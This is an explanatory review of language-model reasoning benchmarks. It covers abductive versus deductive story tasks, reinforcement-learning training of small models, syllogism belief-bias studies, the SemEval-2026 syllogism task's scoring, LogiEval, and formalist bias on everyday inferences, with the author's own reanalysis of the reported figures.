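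Some of the low scores probably reflect formatting problems more than poor reasoning. Qwen3.5-122B got 11% on deduction, while the smaller Qwen3.5-35B got 54%. Qwen2.5-72B similarly scored far below Qwen2.5-32B. The larger model in each family probably often wrote its steps in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, which counts as a failure. It is unlikely to be so much worse than the smaller one at working out who has a ball. The strongest models may have lost points in the same way. GPT-5.4 failed a quarter of the inductive questions, although most of them only require knowing what to call someone's relative.

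### How scoring affects the abductive gap

As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the scoring program accepts different wordings of the hidden event, but not a different event that would explain the story equally well. For example, if the hidden event is Alice giving Bob the ball, the answer that she sold it to him gets no credit. Both answers are good abductions, because a sale changes the owner and holder in exactly the same way as a gift, and nothing else in the story favours one over the other. Hidden starting facts can be ambiguous too, because a story can begin with Alice owning the ball or with her making it.

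This ambiguity alone would not bring the scores down to 26%. In the worst case, every hidden event would be a gift, a sale or an exchange, every hidden fact would be about owning or making something, and the solver would have to guess. If the options were equally common, it would guess a third of the events and half of the facts correctly, or ¾ × ⅓ + ¼ × ½ = 37.5% of the questions.

But abductive solutions also contain about twice as many states as deductive ones, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model were equally likely to get any state wrong, and its errors were independent, doubling the number of states would square its success rate. GPT-5.4's 82.7% would become 68.4%. Multiplying that by 37.5%, the worst case for ambiguity, gives 25.7%, almost exactly its abductive score.

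The real effect must be smaller, because some hidden events are loans, returns, breakages or repairs, which are easier to identify. An exchange also leaves a gap in the other object's history. Still, a model equally good at deduction and abduction could score far lower on abduction in this test. Counting correct answers regardless of the steps would show how much the format matters, but Zhu and colleagues don't report this for existing models. Marking any event that fits as correct would resolve the ambiguity.

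### Training small models

Zhu and colleagues also trained their own models, most of them with 107 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They first trained a model to predict the text of 3.2 million stories and solutions with depths of 1 to 4 and the two lowest levels of complexity. Then they used reinforcement learning on 220,000 questions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer with fully correct steps, 0.2 for a correct answer with flawed steps, and 0 for a wrong answer.

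They repeated the second stage with 15 "recipes", each covering different combinations of depth and complexity. The recipes that covered both deep and complex stories generally worked best. One of them scored 7.2 percentage points higher than a recipe that extended only depth and 5.5 points higher than one that extended only complexity, mainly because it did better on deduction. It had no clear advantage on abduction. Mixing easy and hard questions throughout training also worked better than moving from easy to hard in three stages, by 3.7 points when the stages differed in complexity and 6.1 when they differed in depth.

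**Transfer to new combinations.** To measure how reinforcement learning changed what a model could do, the researchers compared the share of questions it solved at least once in 128 attempts before and after training. On combinations of depth and complexity that the training recipe left out, the gains in deduction, induction and analogy were about 50 to 70% as large as on the combinations it included. Abduction got worse on average. In a pooled analysis of ten recipes, six had statistically significant losses on abduction and none had a significant gain.

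Much of the loss came from forgetting. The largest drop, 18 points, came from a recipe that left out only the easy stories used in the first stage of training, and that model got worse at questions it could previously solve. Abduction scores changed by less than one point under the four recipes that included at least some first-stage combinations. Abductive training thus did not help with new combinations, but it did serious damage mainly when it left out the easy ones.

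The researchers also checked whether the kinds of reasoning improved together across recipes and combinations. The gains in deduction and abduction had a correlation of 0.40, so variation in one statistically accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.62 among recipes that extended depth, but only 0.17 among those that mixed depth and complexity. Induction and analogy were the other strongly related pair.

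These pairs may reflect shared material rather than two underlying reasoning skills, since deduction and abduction both use events, while induction and analogy both use family relations. Learning what a loan does, for example, would help with both event tasks. Zhu and colleagues attribute the correlations partly to this shared material and, for deduction and abduction, also to the deductive step within the abductive tasks. Separating the effects of material and reasoning skill would require new combinations of material and inference, such as recovering a missing family relation or working out from examples what an unfamiliar type of event does.

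**Larger models.** The researchers repeated the whole process for one recipe with networks of different sizes.

| Parameters | Deduction | Abduction | Induction | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 million | 46.6% | 20.7% | 75.6% | 85.4% |
| 107 million | 55.9% | 23.5% | 75.9% | 82.3% |
| 524 million | 62.4% | 31.9% | 82.4% | 95.5% |
| 1.02 billion | 65.5% | 33.5% | 87.6% | 96.2% |

Abduction was the weakest at every size. Its relative improvement was 62%, compared with 41% for deduction, but the gap between them still grew from 26 to 32 points. Two other network designs with about 105 million parameters were also weakest at abduction.

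The largest of these models beat Kimi-K2.6 on everything except deduction, although Kimi-K2.6 has about a thousand times as many parameters. This advantage must largely reflect practice with the stories and the answer format. Zhu and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as fair. For the same reason, an existing model's low score is weak evidence about its general reasoning ability.

With most recipes, reinforcement learning raised the share of analogies that the 107-million-parameter model solved on one attempt from about 10% to about 85%. The share it solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 65% to about 85%, so, unusually, extra attempts hardly helped after training. Zhu and colleagues call this mode collapse and suggest that the model settled on one compact pattern for solving analogies. That pattern could be a memorised template or a reliable general procedure, since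 either would give much the same answer every time.

All these results come from one training run per recipe. The researchers caution that gaps of a few points may not recur in another run, and their significance tests account only for variation from the choice of test questions. Changing the network design alone shifted scores on some kinds of task by up to 7.3 points, about as much as changing the recipe.

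### Reasoning backwards

Zhu and colleagues think abduction is harder because the model must work backwards. A model can find an object's final owner by applying each event in turn to the current state. They argue that finding a missing event requires it to reconstruct the states around each event, compare them, and infer what would turn one into the next. Other objects add more states that the model could confuse with the right ones.

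However, a solver can do these abductive tasks forwards. It can follow the ball from Alice until it reaches an event that should be impossible, Bob lending a ball he doesn't own, and then work out what would make that event possible. If the missing sentence is the starting fact, the first event usually reveals who had the object. The required solution still runs backwards, so Zhu and colleagues could test their explanation by giving some models a forward format for the same questions. If abductive scores rose sharply, the difficulty would lie mostly in the format.

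The small models provide some evidence that ambiguous answers are not the only cause of the gap. At depth 10, with the best recipe, a model solved about 35% of deductive questions at least once in 128 attempts, but only about 5% of abductive ones. With so many attempts, a model would normally try both "gave" and "sold". The gap could still come from the longer backward solutions, since an error in any state makes the whole attempt fail.

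Another experiment suggests that the format matters. When the researchers rewarded only the final answer, the abduction score fell below its level before reinforcement learning. Giving 20% of the reward for correct steps reversed the drop. The test requires correct steps, so a model trained only on answers could get better at finding the missing event and still score lower.

Zhu and colleagues connect their results to the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". *LEDOM* (2025) describes a language model that overcame this problem after being trained to predict text from right to left. Given an ending in which Mike quits his job, the model also wrote a coherent account of the events leading up to it. Left-to-right training may therefore make some backward inferences harder. But the reversal curse concerns facts learned during training, whereas here the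 whole story is in the prompt, where the model can consult any part of it.

Formal proofs offer a rough comparison. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Grok-4 scored 85% at writing proofs and 69% at filling gaps in existing ones. The paper suggests that filling gaps is harder because inverse tasks can be at least as hard computationally as forward ones, and because the solver must also understand someone else's proof. Both reasons could apply to stories with missing events. Still, Grok-4's score dropped 16 points, while GPT-5.4's dropped 56 on the stories. The tests and models differ, but backward problems evidently don't always cause such a large drop.

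### Unequal training

A different explanation is that models get less practice at abduction. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is true of existing models, whose training emphasizes deductive tasks. The training set the researchers used was also uneven, with 140,000 deductive questions, 60,000 abductive ones, and 10,000 each for induction and analogy. When they replaced some of the deductive questions with abductive ones, abduction improved, though other kinds of reasoning sometimes got worse.

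The number of questions can't be the whole explanation, because induction and analogy had a sixth as many as abduction and scored much higher. Their questions were also easier, which affects how much a model learns from each one. The researchers had the model try each question six times, and if all six attempts fail, there is nothing to reinforce. A model with a 5% chance of solving a question on each attempt will fail all six about 74% of the time, while one with a 50% chance will do so less than 2% of the time. Abduction may therefore have provided much less useful training than its 60,000 questions suggest.

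In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) reused Hu and colleagues' three tasks, with some revisions, to train two 8-billion-parameter models on one kind of reasoning at a time. The training data had 8,800 abductive questions, 4,300 inductive and 3,400 deductive. Abductive training transferred worst despite having the most questions. It improved deduction in 4 of 16 set-ups and induction in 5, while deductive training improved induction and abduction in 9 each.

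However, abduction wasn't always the hardest to learn. With the most effective training method for each kind, Llama-3.1-8B gained 56 points on deduction, 46 on induction and 42 on abduction. Qwen3-8B gained least on induction, at about 10 points, compared with about 11 on abduction and 12 on deduction.

The quality of the training material may also have weakened the results of abductive training. The models learned from solutions written by two larger models, and Cao and colleagues didn't remove the wrong solutions. One of the larger models solved only 16% of the abductive problems, compared with 33% of the deductive and 55% of the inductive ones, so adding abductive problems also added many wrong solutions. On tests in everyday language, Qwen3-8B scored about the same whichever kind of reasoning it was trained on. Its best averages were 70.1% after deductive training, 69.5% after inductive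 and 69.3% after abductive.

Hu and colleagues avoided both problems by using equal numbers of questions and rewarding correct answers. Their model with 7 billion parameters gained 1.4 points in mathematics, coding and science from deductive training, 1.7 from inductive and 1.2 from abductive. Their model with 32 billion parameters gained 3.5, 2.3 and 2.0 points, respectively. Abductive training therefore helped almost as much as inductive training, but these gains are in other subjects, and a model could make them without getting better at finding a missing event.

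## Syllogism experiments taken from psychology

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, each saying that all, no, or some A are B, or that some A are not B. Syllogisms are much shorter than a story about ten gifts and loans, so they barely test the ability to keep track of many steps. Psychologists have long used them to study how people's beliefs interfere with their logic, and researchers now use them to study the same effect in language models. Strong models judge 98% or more of plain English syllogisms correctly. Many of the remaining errors come from ambiguous wording or wrong answer keys.

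### Forms and figures

Logicians use a letter for each of the four sentence forms.

| Letter | Form | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| A | All S are P | Nothing is an S without being a P |
| E | No S are P | Nothing is both an S and a P |
| I | Some S are P | At least one thing is both |
| O | Some S are not P | At least one S is not a P |

A syllogism has three terms. S and P are the subject and predicate of the conclusion, and the middle term M appears in both premises. The position of M in the premises determines the syllogism's figure.

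| Figure | Premise containing P | Premise containing S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M–P | S–M |
| 2 | P–M | S–M |
| 3 | M–P | M–S |
| 4 | P–M | M–S |

Each of the three sentences can take any of the four forms, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. Each combination can occur in any of the four figures, so there are 256 possible syllogisms. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) lists the 24 that are traditionally valid, six in each figure.

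The count of 24 valid forms depends on the assumption that the things named in the premises exist. One example is the argument "All dragons are reptiles. All dragons breathe fire. Therefore, some reptiles breathe fire." In Aristotle's logic, "all dragons are reptiles" implies that there are dragons, so the conclusion follows. In modern logic, the same sentence means "if anything is a dragon, it is a reptile", which is true if there are no dragons. Both premises can then be true while no reptile breathes fire. Nine of the 24 forms, including this one, draw a conclusion about "some" from two premises about "all" or "none". They are invalid without the assumption, which leaves 15 valid forms.

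There are 64 possible pairs of premises (16 combinations of sentence forms in each of four figures). Even with the existence assumption, 37 of them support no conclusion about how S and P are related, in either order, so the right answer to what follows from them is "nothing".

### Validity and believability

An argument can be valid with an absurd conclusion, or invalid with a true one. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) gives an example of each.

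| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

The two valid arguments have the same form, and so do the two invalid ones. Anyone who rejects the argument about mice but accepts the one about roses is therefore responding to the content.

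Evans, Barston and Pollard studied this belief bias in people in 1983. In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that it is a response bias, meaning that a believable conclusion makes people more willing to answer "valid" whether or not the argument is valid. They also criticised the usual measures, which subtract one acceptance rate from another, because the same difference can mean different things at different starting rates. Experiments on language models have a similar measurement problem.

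### Fourteen models and 160 syllogisms

Poddar and colleagues adapted 40 syllogisms from psychological research and made three more versions of each. One version replaced the ordinary words with invented ones such as "blargs" and "zimons", another reversed the order of the premises, and the third did both. Fourteen models judged all 160 syllogisms under four kinds of prompt and three randomness settings.

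Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 99.6% correct, followed by GPT-OSS-20B (99.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (99.3%). All three are reasoning models that are now well behind the best models. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, got 51.9%, slightly less than the score for always answering "invalid".

Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave the same answer to all four versions of a syllogism 99% of the time, so its judgements hardly depended on the subject matter or the order of the premises. However, consistency is weak evidence of reasoning ability unless the answers are also accurate. Llama 3.2 3B gave matching answers to ordinary and nonsense versions 92% of the time, largely because it answered "invalid" to about nine questions in ten.

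To measure belief bias, the researchers compared accuracy on congruent syllogisms, which are either valid and believable or invalid and unbelievable, with accuracy on incongruent ones, where logic and belief conflict. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate on congruent syllogisms.

However, the two groups contain very different shares of valid arguments. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so only 38 of the 160 conclusions are believable. Of the 160 arguments, 76 are valid and 84 are invalid. If x of the valid arguments are believable, then 38 − x of the invalid ones are believable and the other 46 + x are not. The paper reports 82 congruent syllogisms, so x + (46 + x) = 82, and x = 18.

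| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

Invalid arguments therefore make up 64 of the 82 congruent syllogisms but only 20 of the 78 incongruent ones. A model that always answered "invalid" would get 78% of the congruent group and 26% of the incongruent group right, so it would show a belief bias of 52 points even though its answers did not depend on the arguments.

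Several of the models leaned heavily towards one answer. Qwen3-Next Thinking accepted only 42.8% of valid arguments and almost no invalid ones. If it accepted valid arguments at that rate whatever their content, it would get (18 × 0.428 + 64 × 0.997) / 82 = 87% of the congruent group right and (58 × 0.428 + 20 × 0.997) / 78 = 57% of the incongruent group, a gap of about 30 points. The reported gap was 28. The same calculation for other models gives mixed results.

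| Model | Accuracy | Reported belief bias | Bias expected from response bias alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9% | 12.5 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 72.7% | 28.0 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 31.6 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | −13.7 | −25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 46.9 | 43 |

Response bias alone would produce an average gap of about 7 points across all 14 models, which leaves about 4 of the reported 10.8 points unexplained. Belief still seems to have affected some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemma 3 27B each had a gap 10 points larger than their response bias alone would produce, although Gemma's reported bias was negative because it accepted too many arguments.

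Leaving out the nonsense versions would remove most of the problem. Every version of a syllogism has the same validity, so the 80 nonsense items must include 38 valid and 42 invalid arguments. The other 80 therefore split almost evenly into 18 valid and believable, 20 valid and unbelievable, 20 invalid and believable, and 22 invalid and unbelievable. A model that always answered "invalid" would show a bias of only 5 points on these 80 items.

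Poddar and colleagues also conclude that the best models struggle to judge whether a statement is plausible, but their evidence doesn't test this. They measured how often a model's verdict on validity matched the conclusion's believability, which was about 52% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt asked only about validity, and a model that judged validity perfectly would score 51%, because validity and believability agree on only 82 of the syllogisms.

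### The SemEval competition

In 2026, SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing, included a task in which teams had to build systems that judge whether syllogisms are valid, regardless of their content. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is believable, but the argument is invalid. The task had four parts: English syllogisms, English syllogisms with irrelevant premises added, syllogisms in twelve languages, and a combination of the last two.

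The organisers combined accuracy with a measure that they call the content effect (CE). It compares accuracy in four groups, here written VB, VU, IB and IU for valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable:

CE = ¼ (|VB − VU| + |IB − IU| + |VB − IB| + |VU − IU|)

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

A single mistake can lower the score by more than 40 points. The English test set has 191 syllogisms, or about 48 in each group. One mistake in a group of 47 lowers that group's accuracy by 2.13 points. This affects two of the four differences, so CE is 2 × 2.13 / 4 = 1.06. Overall accuracy is 99.48%, so the score is 99.48 / (1 + ln 2.06), or about 57.7. Two teams have exactly this result on the leaderboard that Muhamad and colleagues reproduce. Another team made four mistakes but scored 95.8, evidently because it made one in each group, which kept its accuracy almost equal across groups.

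Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out how large the content effect would be for a system that is equally accurate in all four groups. Chance still makes the measured accuracies differ. For accuracy a and N syllogisms in each group, the expected value is approximately

CE ≈ 200 √(a(1 − a) / πN)

With 98% accuracy and 48 syllogisms per group, this gives 2.3, which lowers the score to about 45. The researchers compared the English submissions with simulated systems of this kind, and only four submissions had a content effect too large for chance to explain.

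The measure also counts response bias as a content effect, because two of its four terms compare valid arguments with invalid ones. A system that always answers "invalid" has a content effect of 50. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) had a language model turn each argument into logical formulas and passed these to Z3, a program that checks whether formulas can all be true together. Z3 has no access to the meaning of the words, but the system still had a content effect of 26 because it rejected about half of the valid arguments.

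Averaging VB − VU and IU − IB would better isolate the effect of belief. The average is positive only if a system answers "valid" more often when the conclusion is believable, and it is zero if the system always gives the same answer. For the Z3 system it is about −2. Akinfaderin and Diallo also had five combinations of model and prompt vote on each argument. The average for that vote is 0.8, so belief had very little influence on the majority answer.

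### Models alone and with logic programs

Many teams used a language model to rewrite each sentence in a standard form and a conventional program to decide whether the conclusion followed. The table compares these systems with language models used alone. Each team tested different syllogisms, so only results from the same team are directly comparable.

| Team | System | Accuracy | Content effect |
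|---|---|---|---|
| Kartáč and colleagues | Qwen3 4B Thinking alone | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| | Qwen3 4B Thinking with a theorem prover | 95.8% | 2.3 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo | Vote of five model and prompt combinations | 93.4% | 3.4 |
| | The same, with Z3 deciding 3–2 votes | 94.3% | 2.9 |
| | Z3 deciding everything | 74.7% | 26.3 |
| Muhamad and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash alone | 98.4% | 2.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash with a table of valid forms | 100% | 0 |

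At least nine teams scored 100 on the English validity task. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, did so in much the same way as Muhamad and colleagues, by identifying each argument's form and checking whether it was one of the 24 valid ones. Judging validity takes no reasoning once the form is known. The difficult part is identifying the form, which requires recognising, for example, that "there are no humans that are not made of glass" means "all humans are made of glass".

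Kartáč and colleagues tested translating arguments and evaluating them separately in their small model, Qwen3 4B Thinking. When the model judged its own formulas instead of passing them to the theorem prover, its accuracy was 79.2%, lower than when it judged the original text. It was evidently better at translating arguments than at evaluating them. Part of the shortfall may come from the existence assumption, which standard formulas leave out and the researchers had to add for the theorem prover.

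A model can also do well without outside help if its training discourages it from relying on content. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the older Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms with placeholders instead of real things. It reached 96.3% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15. By Kartáč and colleagues' formula, chance alone would produce a content effect of about 3 at that accuracy, so the result shows no sign of belief bias.

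The way researchers run a model can matter as much as the model itself. GPT-OSS-20B was almost perfect in Poddar and colleagues' tests, but Akinfaderin and Diallo left it and the larger GPT-OSS model out of their vote because both had scored only 14.7 to 21.0 in preliminary tests, about the same as Z3 alone. The two studies used different syllogisms and prompts, and Akinfaderin and Diallo counted any reply their program could not read as "invalid", which could easily make a competent model look both inaccurate and biased.

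### Where the errors are

Akinfaderin and Diallo's five voters did worst on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, judging 90.2% of them correctly. They judged 91.9% of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions correctly, compared with 96% of valid arguments, whether or not the conclusion was believable. Their main weakness was accepting invalid arguments, and they did so slightly more often when the conclusion was believable.

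Muhamad and colleagues describe two cases in which Gemini 3 Flash accepted an invalid argument, and attribute both to plausibility. They print one of the arguments: no bikes are cars, every bike is a vehicle, so some vehicles are bikes. The answer key marks it invalid, but if every bike is a vehicle and bikes exist, some vehicles must be bikes. The task's organisers confirmed to Kartáč and colleagues that it assumes existence. The model's deduction was therefore correct, although the argument isn't a proper syllogism, because "bikes" appears in all three sentences and there is no middle term.

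Gemini 3 Flash also rejected two valid arguments, apparently because it had trouble with phrases such as "a number of". Misreading affects valid arguments more than invalid ones, because misreading one sentence of a valid argument usually means the conclusion no longer follows, but misreading an invalid argument seldom makes it valid. Akinfaderin and Diallo give this explanation for the Z3 system's many rejections. When Z3 decided the close votes, it wrongly overruled the majority 11 times, each time by rejecting a valid argument.

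At least one of those rejections probably has another cause. The rejected argument is that all roses are flowers and no flowers are trees, so some trees are not roses. This is valid only if trees exist. Akinfaderin and Diallo's formulas assume that the subject of each universal premise exists, which covers roses and flowers but not trees. Z3 would therefore reject the argument even if the language model had read every sentence correctly.

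Kartáč and colleagues checked all 21 of their system's answers that were marked wrong on 500 training examples. The answer key was wrong in ten cases, nine involved ambiguous wording or conventions of Aristotelian logic, and only two were clear errors by the system. On the test set, six of the ten answers marked wrong were ambiguous cases and four were clear errors.

The premise "It is not true that any flower is a plant" can mean either that not every flower is a plant or that no flower is. If all roses are flowers, "some roses are not plants" follows from the second reading but not from the first. The answer key uses the second reading, while the researchers' system used the first. A score of 98% on such material may be as high as a careful reasoner could get without learning the key's conventions.

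**Reversed premises and "nothing follows".** Reversing the premises has little effect on the best models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers were 99% consistent across versions of the same syllogism. Weaker models were much less consistent, and Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to all four versions only 52% of the time. There is less evidence about cases where nothing follows, because both Poddar and colleagues and the SemEval organisers gave the model a conclusion to judge, and rejecting one conclusion is easier than realising that no conclusion is possible.

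Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy changed little when syllogisms included irrelevant premises or were written in other languages, but it fell by more than 11 points when the two changes were combined.

| Syllogisms | Gemini 3 Flash alone | With a table of valid forms |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98.4% | 100% |
| English, irrelevant premises | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| Twelve languages | 96.9% | 100% |
| Twelve languages, irrelevant premises | 87.0% | 90.6% |

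In the last two rows, the system with the table also translated words such as "all" and "some" into English first. Muhamad and colleagues attribute most errors in the combined condition to distraction, because models often picked premises on a related subject instead of those that support the conclusion. They attribute errors in other languages mainly to misread quantifiers.

Translation may explain some of these errors better. In a Spanish example, the premises are that not every *llave* (key or spanner) is an object and that every *llave inglesa* (adjustable spanner) is a tool. The conclusion is that some tools are not objects. The answer key marks the argument as valid, presumably because the English original used one word in both premises. In Spanish, the *llaves* that are not objects need not be adjustable spanners, so Gemini 3 Flash was right to reject the argument. In an Italian example,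 the premises mention *polli* and the conclusion *galline*, two words for chickens. Muhamad and colleagues attribute the rejection of this argument to distracting premises, but the change of word would also justify it.

Some labels also look wrong in any language. In another Spanish example, the premises are that every vegetable is edible and every carrot is a vegetable, and the conclusion is that there are no carrots that are not edible. The answer key marks this invalid, although the conclusion plainly follows in the English version. One of the wrong labels that Kartáč and colleagues found in the training data is for a syllogism with the same form and the same double negative in its conclusion.

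Systems can still predict the answer key despite these problems. On the leaderboards, the system in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which relied on training with synthetic data, matched every validity label in the two middle conditions, and another team matched every label in the combined condition. If the mistakes in the key follow a pattern, a system trained on the competition's examples could learn to reproduce them.

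### Why LogiEval's syllogisms look harder

Models scored far lower on the 308 syllogism questions in LogiEval, the collection of exam questions. The seven reasoning models that Liu and colleagues tested in early 2025 scored between 52% (Grok 3) and 73% (QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1). On the 100 syllogism questions in LogiEval's hard subset, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 16%.

Liu and colleagues describe the lowest scores as nearly random, but guessing among five options would give only 20%. Gemini scored 70% on all 308 questions, so it made about 92 mistakes, and 84 mistakes were on the 100 hard questions. If the two sets of results are consistent, it got about 96% of the other 208 right, which is close to its successors' performance on simple validity tests. Because Gemini answered nearly all of those questions correctly but did no better than guessing on the hard ones, something other than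 harder logic probably makes the hard ones difficult.

The question format may be part of the explanation. LogiEval draws partly on Indian bank examinations, whose syllogism questions typically give two conclusions and ask whether only the first follows, only the second, either, neither or both. The solver has to judge both conclusions and combine the judgements correctly. A model that judges 95% of single conclusions correctly would get both right about 90% of the time, which accounts for a small part of the gap.

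The "either" option could cause more trouble. Suppose the premises are that some pens are books and some books are red, and the proposed conclusions are "some pens are red" and "no pens are red". Neither conclusion follows from the premises, so a strict logician would answer "neither". But one of them must be true, and by convention these exams usually expect "either". A model that didn't know the convention would consistently fail such questions, however good its logic. Similarly, if the exam assumes that "all A are B" implies "some A are B", a model that follows modern logic, which doesn't assume that any A exist, will reject conclusions that the answer key accepts.

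The test itself may also be faulty. The main prompt printed in the paper's appendix lists four options and asks for an answer from A to D. If Liu and colleagues used it unchanged for questions with five options, the models never received the fifth and could not have answered correctly when it was the right one. If correct answers were spread evenly, no model could then score much above 80%. The questions missing their correct answer would, like other faulty questions, collect in the hard subset.

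None of this explains why o4-mini got 55% and DeepSeek-R1 73% on the same questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 benefited from training on formal verification, though the two models may also have followed different conventions. Breaking down the errors by correct answer would help show whether a missing option or an unfamiliar convention caused them. If an option was missing, every model would fail almost all the questions where the fifth option was correct, while an unfamiliar convention would concentrate the errors on "either" questions and on those that depend on existence.

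## Inferences on which formal logic and everyday judgement disagree

The answers to some of the disputed syllogisms depended on a convention of logic, such as whether "all A are B" implies that any As exist. Formal logic and everyday judgement disagree about other inferences too, and testing models on these shows which standard they follow. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on such inferences in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*. The reasoning models mostly followed formal logic, even to conclusions that sound absurd. Models without reasoning training usually stayed closer to everyday judgement.

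### Ten patterns

The test has 200 short arguments, 20 for each of ten patterns. "Formal logic" here means classical logic and its standard extensions to obligation, permission and possibility.

| Pattern | Example | Formally valid | Acceptable in everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If it rains, the path gets wet. It is raining. So the path is wet. | Yes | Yes |
| Modus tollens | If it rains, the path gets wet. The path is dry. So it isn't raining. | Yes | Yes |
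| Vacuous truth | Paris is not in Spain. So if Paris is in Spain, cats can fly. | Yes | No |
| Ross's paradox | You must post the letter. So you must post it or burn it. | Yes | No |
| Free choice (permission) | You may have tea or coffee. So you may have tea. | No | Yes |
| Free choice (possibility) | The keys might be upstairs or in the car. So they might be upstairs. | No | Yes |
| Scalar implicature (permission) | You may take the train. So you may also not take it. | No | Yes |
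| Scalar implicature (possibility) | It might rain. So it might not rain. | No | Yes |
| Adding a claim | It is raining. So it is raining and cold. | No | No |
| Picking one alternative | It must be raining or snowing. So it must be raining. | No | No |

Classical logic treats "if P, then Q" as "either P is false or Q is true", which logicians call the material conditional. The whole sentence is therefore true whenever P is false, whether or not Q is true.

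In the standard logic of obligation, "you must do A" means that you do A in every scenario the rules permit. If you post the letter in every such scenario, then you also post it or burn it in every such scenario, so "you must post the letter" implies "you must post the letter or burn it". This inference is known as Ross's paradox, and ordinary listeners object to it because "post it or burn it" sounds like a choice.

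In formal logic, "You may do A" means that you do A in at least one permitted scenario. "You may have tea or coffee" is therefore true even if you have only coffee in every permitted scenario, so formal logic rejects the free choice inference from that sentence to "You may have tea."

A scalar implicature is a conclusion that listeners draw because a speaker chose a weaker word over a stronger one. Someone who says "you may take the train" could have said "you must", so the listener infers that the train is optional. This inference is not valid in formal logic, because "you may" is still true when "you must" is true.

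### Agreement with everyday judgement

The researchers wrote or collected a few examples of each pattern and had Gemini 3 Flash generate more, from which annotators with expertise in logic chose the final 20. Models had to say whether the conclusion followed, answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined". The table gives the share of answers that matched the everyday label, averaged over four reasoning models and three non-reasoning ones.

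| Pattern | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning, with chain of thought | Non-reasoning, answering at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Modus tollens | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Vacuous truth | 1.3% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Ross's paradox | 12.5% | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Free choice (permission) | 36.3% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| Free choice (possibility) | 58.8% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Scalar implicature (permission) | 16.3% | 38.3% | 53.3% |
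| Scalar implicature (possibility) | 2.5% | 41.7% | 61.7% |
| Adding a claim | 100% | 88.3% | 56.7% |
| Picking one alternative | 100% | 90.0% | 63.3% |

The reasoning models made no mistakes where formal logic and everyday judgement agree. Where the two disagree, two pairs of models help to isolate the effect of training, because the models in each pair started from the same base network. On vacuous truth and Ross's paradox together, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B matched everyday judgement 2.5% of the time, while the non-reasoning version with a chain of thought matched it 66.7% of the time. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figures were 22.5% and 42.5%.

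Writing out steps brought the non-reasoning models much closer to everyday judgement on Ross's paradox, but moved them further from it on free choice and scalar implicature.

### Formalist bias

To summarise the disagreements, Ozeki and colleagues define formalist bias on the 120 arguments whose two labels differ:

formalist bias = F − E

F is the share of answers that match the formal label, and E is the share that match the everyday label. The score runs from −1 (all answers match the everyday label) to +1 (all match the formal label), and an answer of "undetermined" counts towards neither F nor E. The researchers measured the score with no special instruction, with an instruction to answer as people naturally would, and with one to use strict formal logic.

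| Model | No special instruction | Everyday instruction | Formal instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.99 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.36 | −0.50 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.45 | −0.52 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chain of thought | −0.41 | −0.51 | −0.13 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, chain of thought | −0.12 | −0.37 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct, chain of thought | −0.27 | −0.65 | 0.95 |

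The measure is sensitive to response bias. Of the 120 arguments, 40 are formally valid, so always answering "yes" would score −0.33 and always answering "no" would score +0.33. This matters most for Llama, which accepted 93% of the free choice and implicature arguments but also 75% of the vacuous truth and Ross arguments. If valid and invalid arguments counted equally, its score would be −0.18 instead of −0.41, so much of its apparent everyday judgement is a tendency to answer "yes". The same correction raises Qwen3-30B Thinking from 0.45 to about 0.57, so response bias doesn't explain why the reasoning models favour formal logic.

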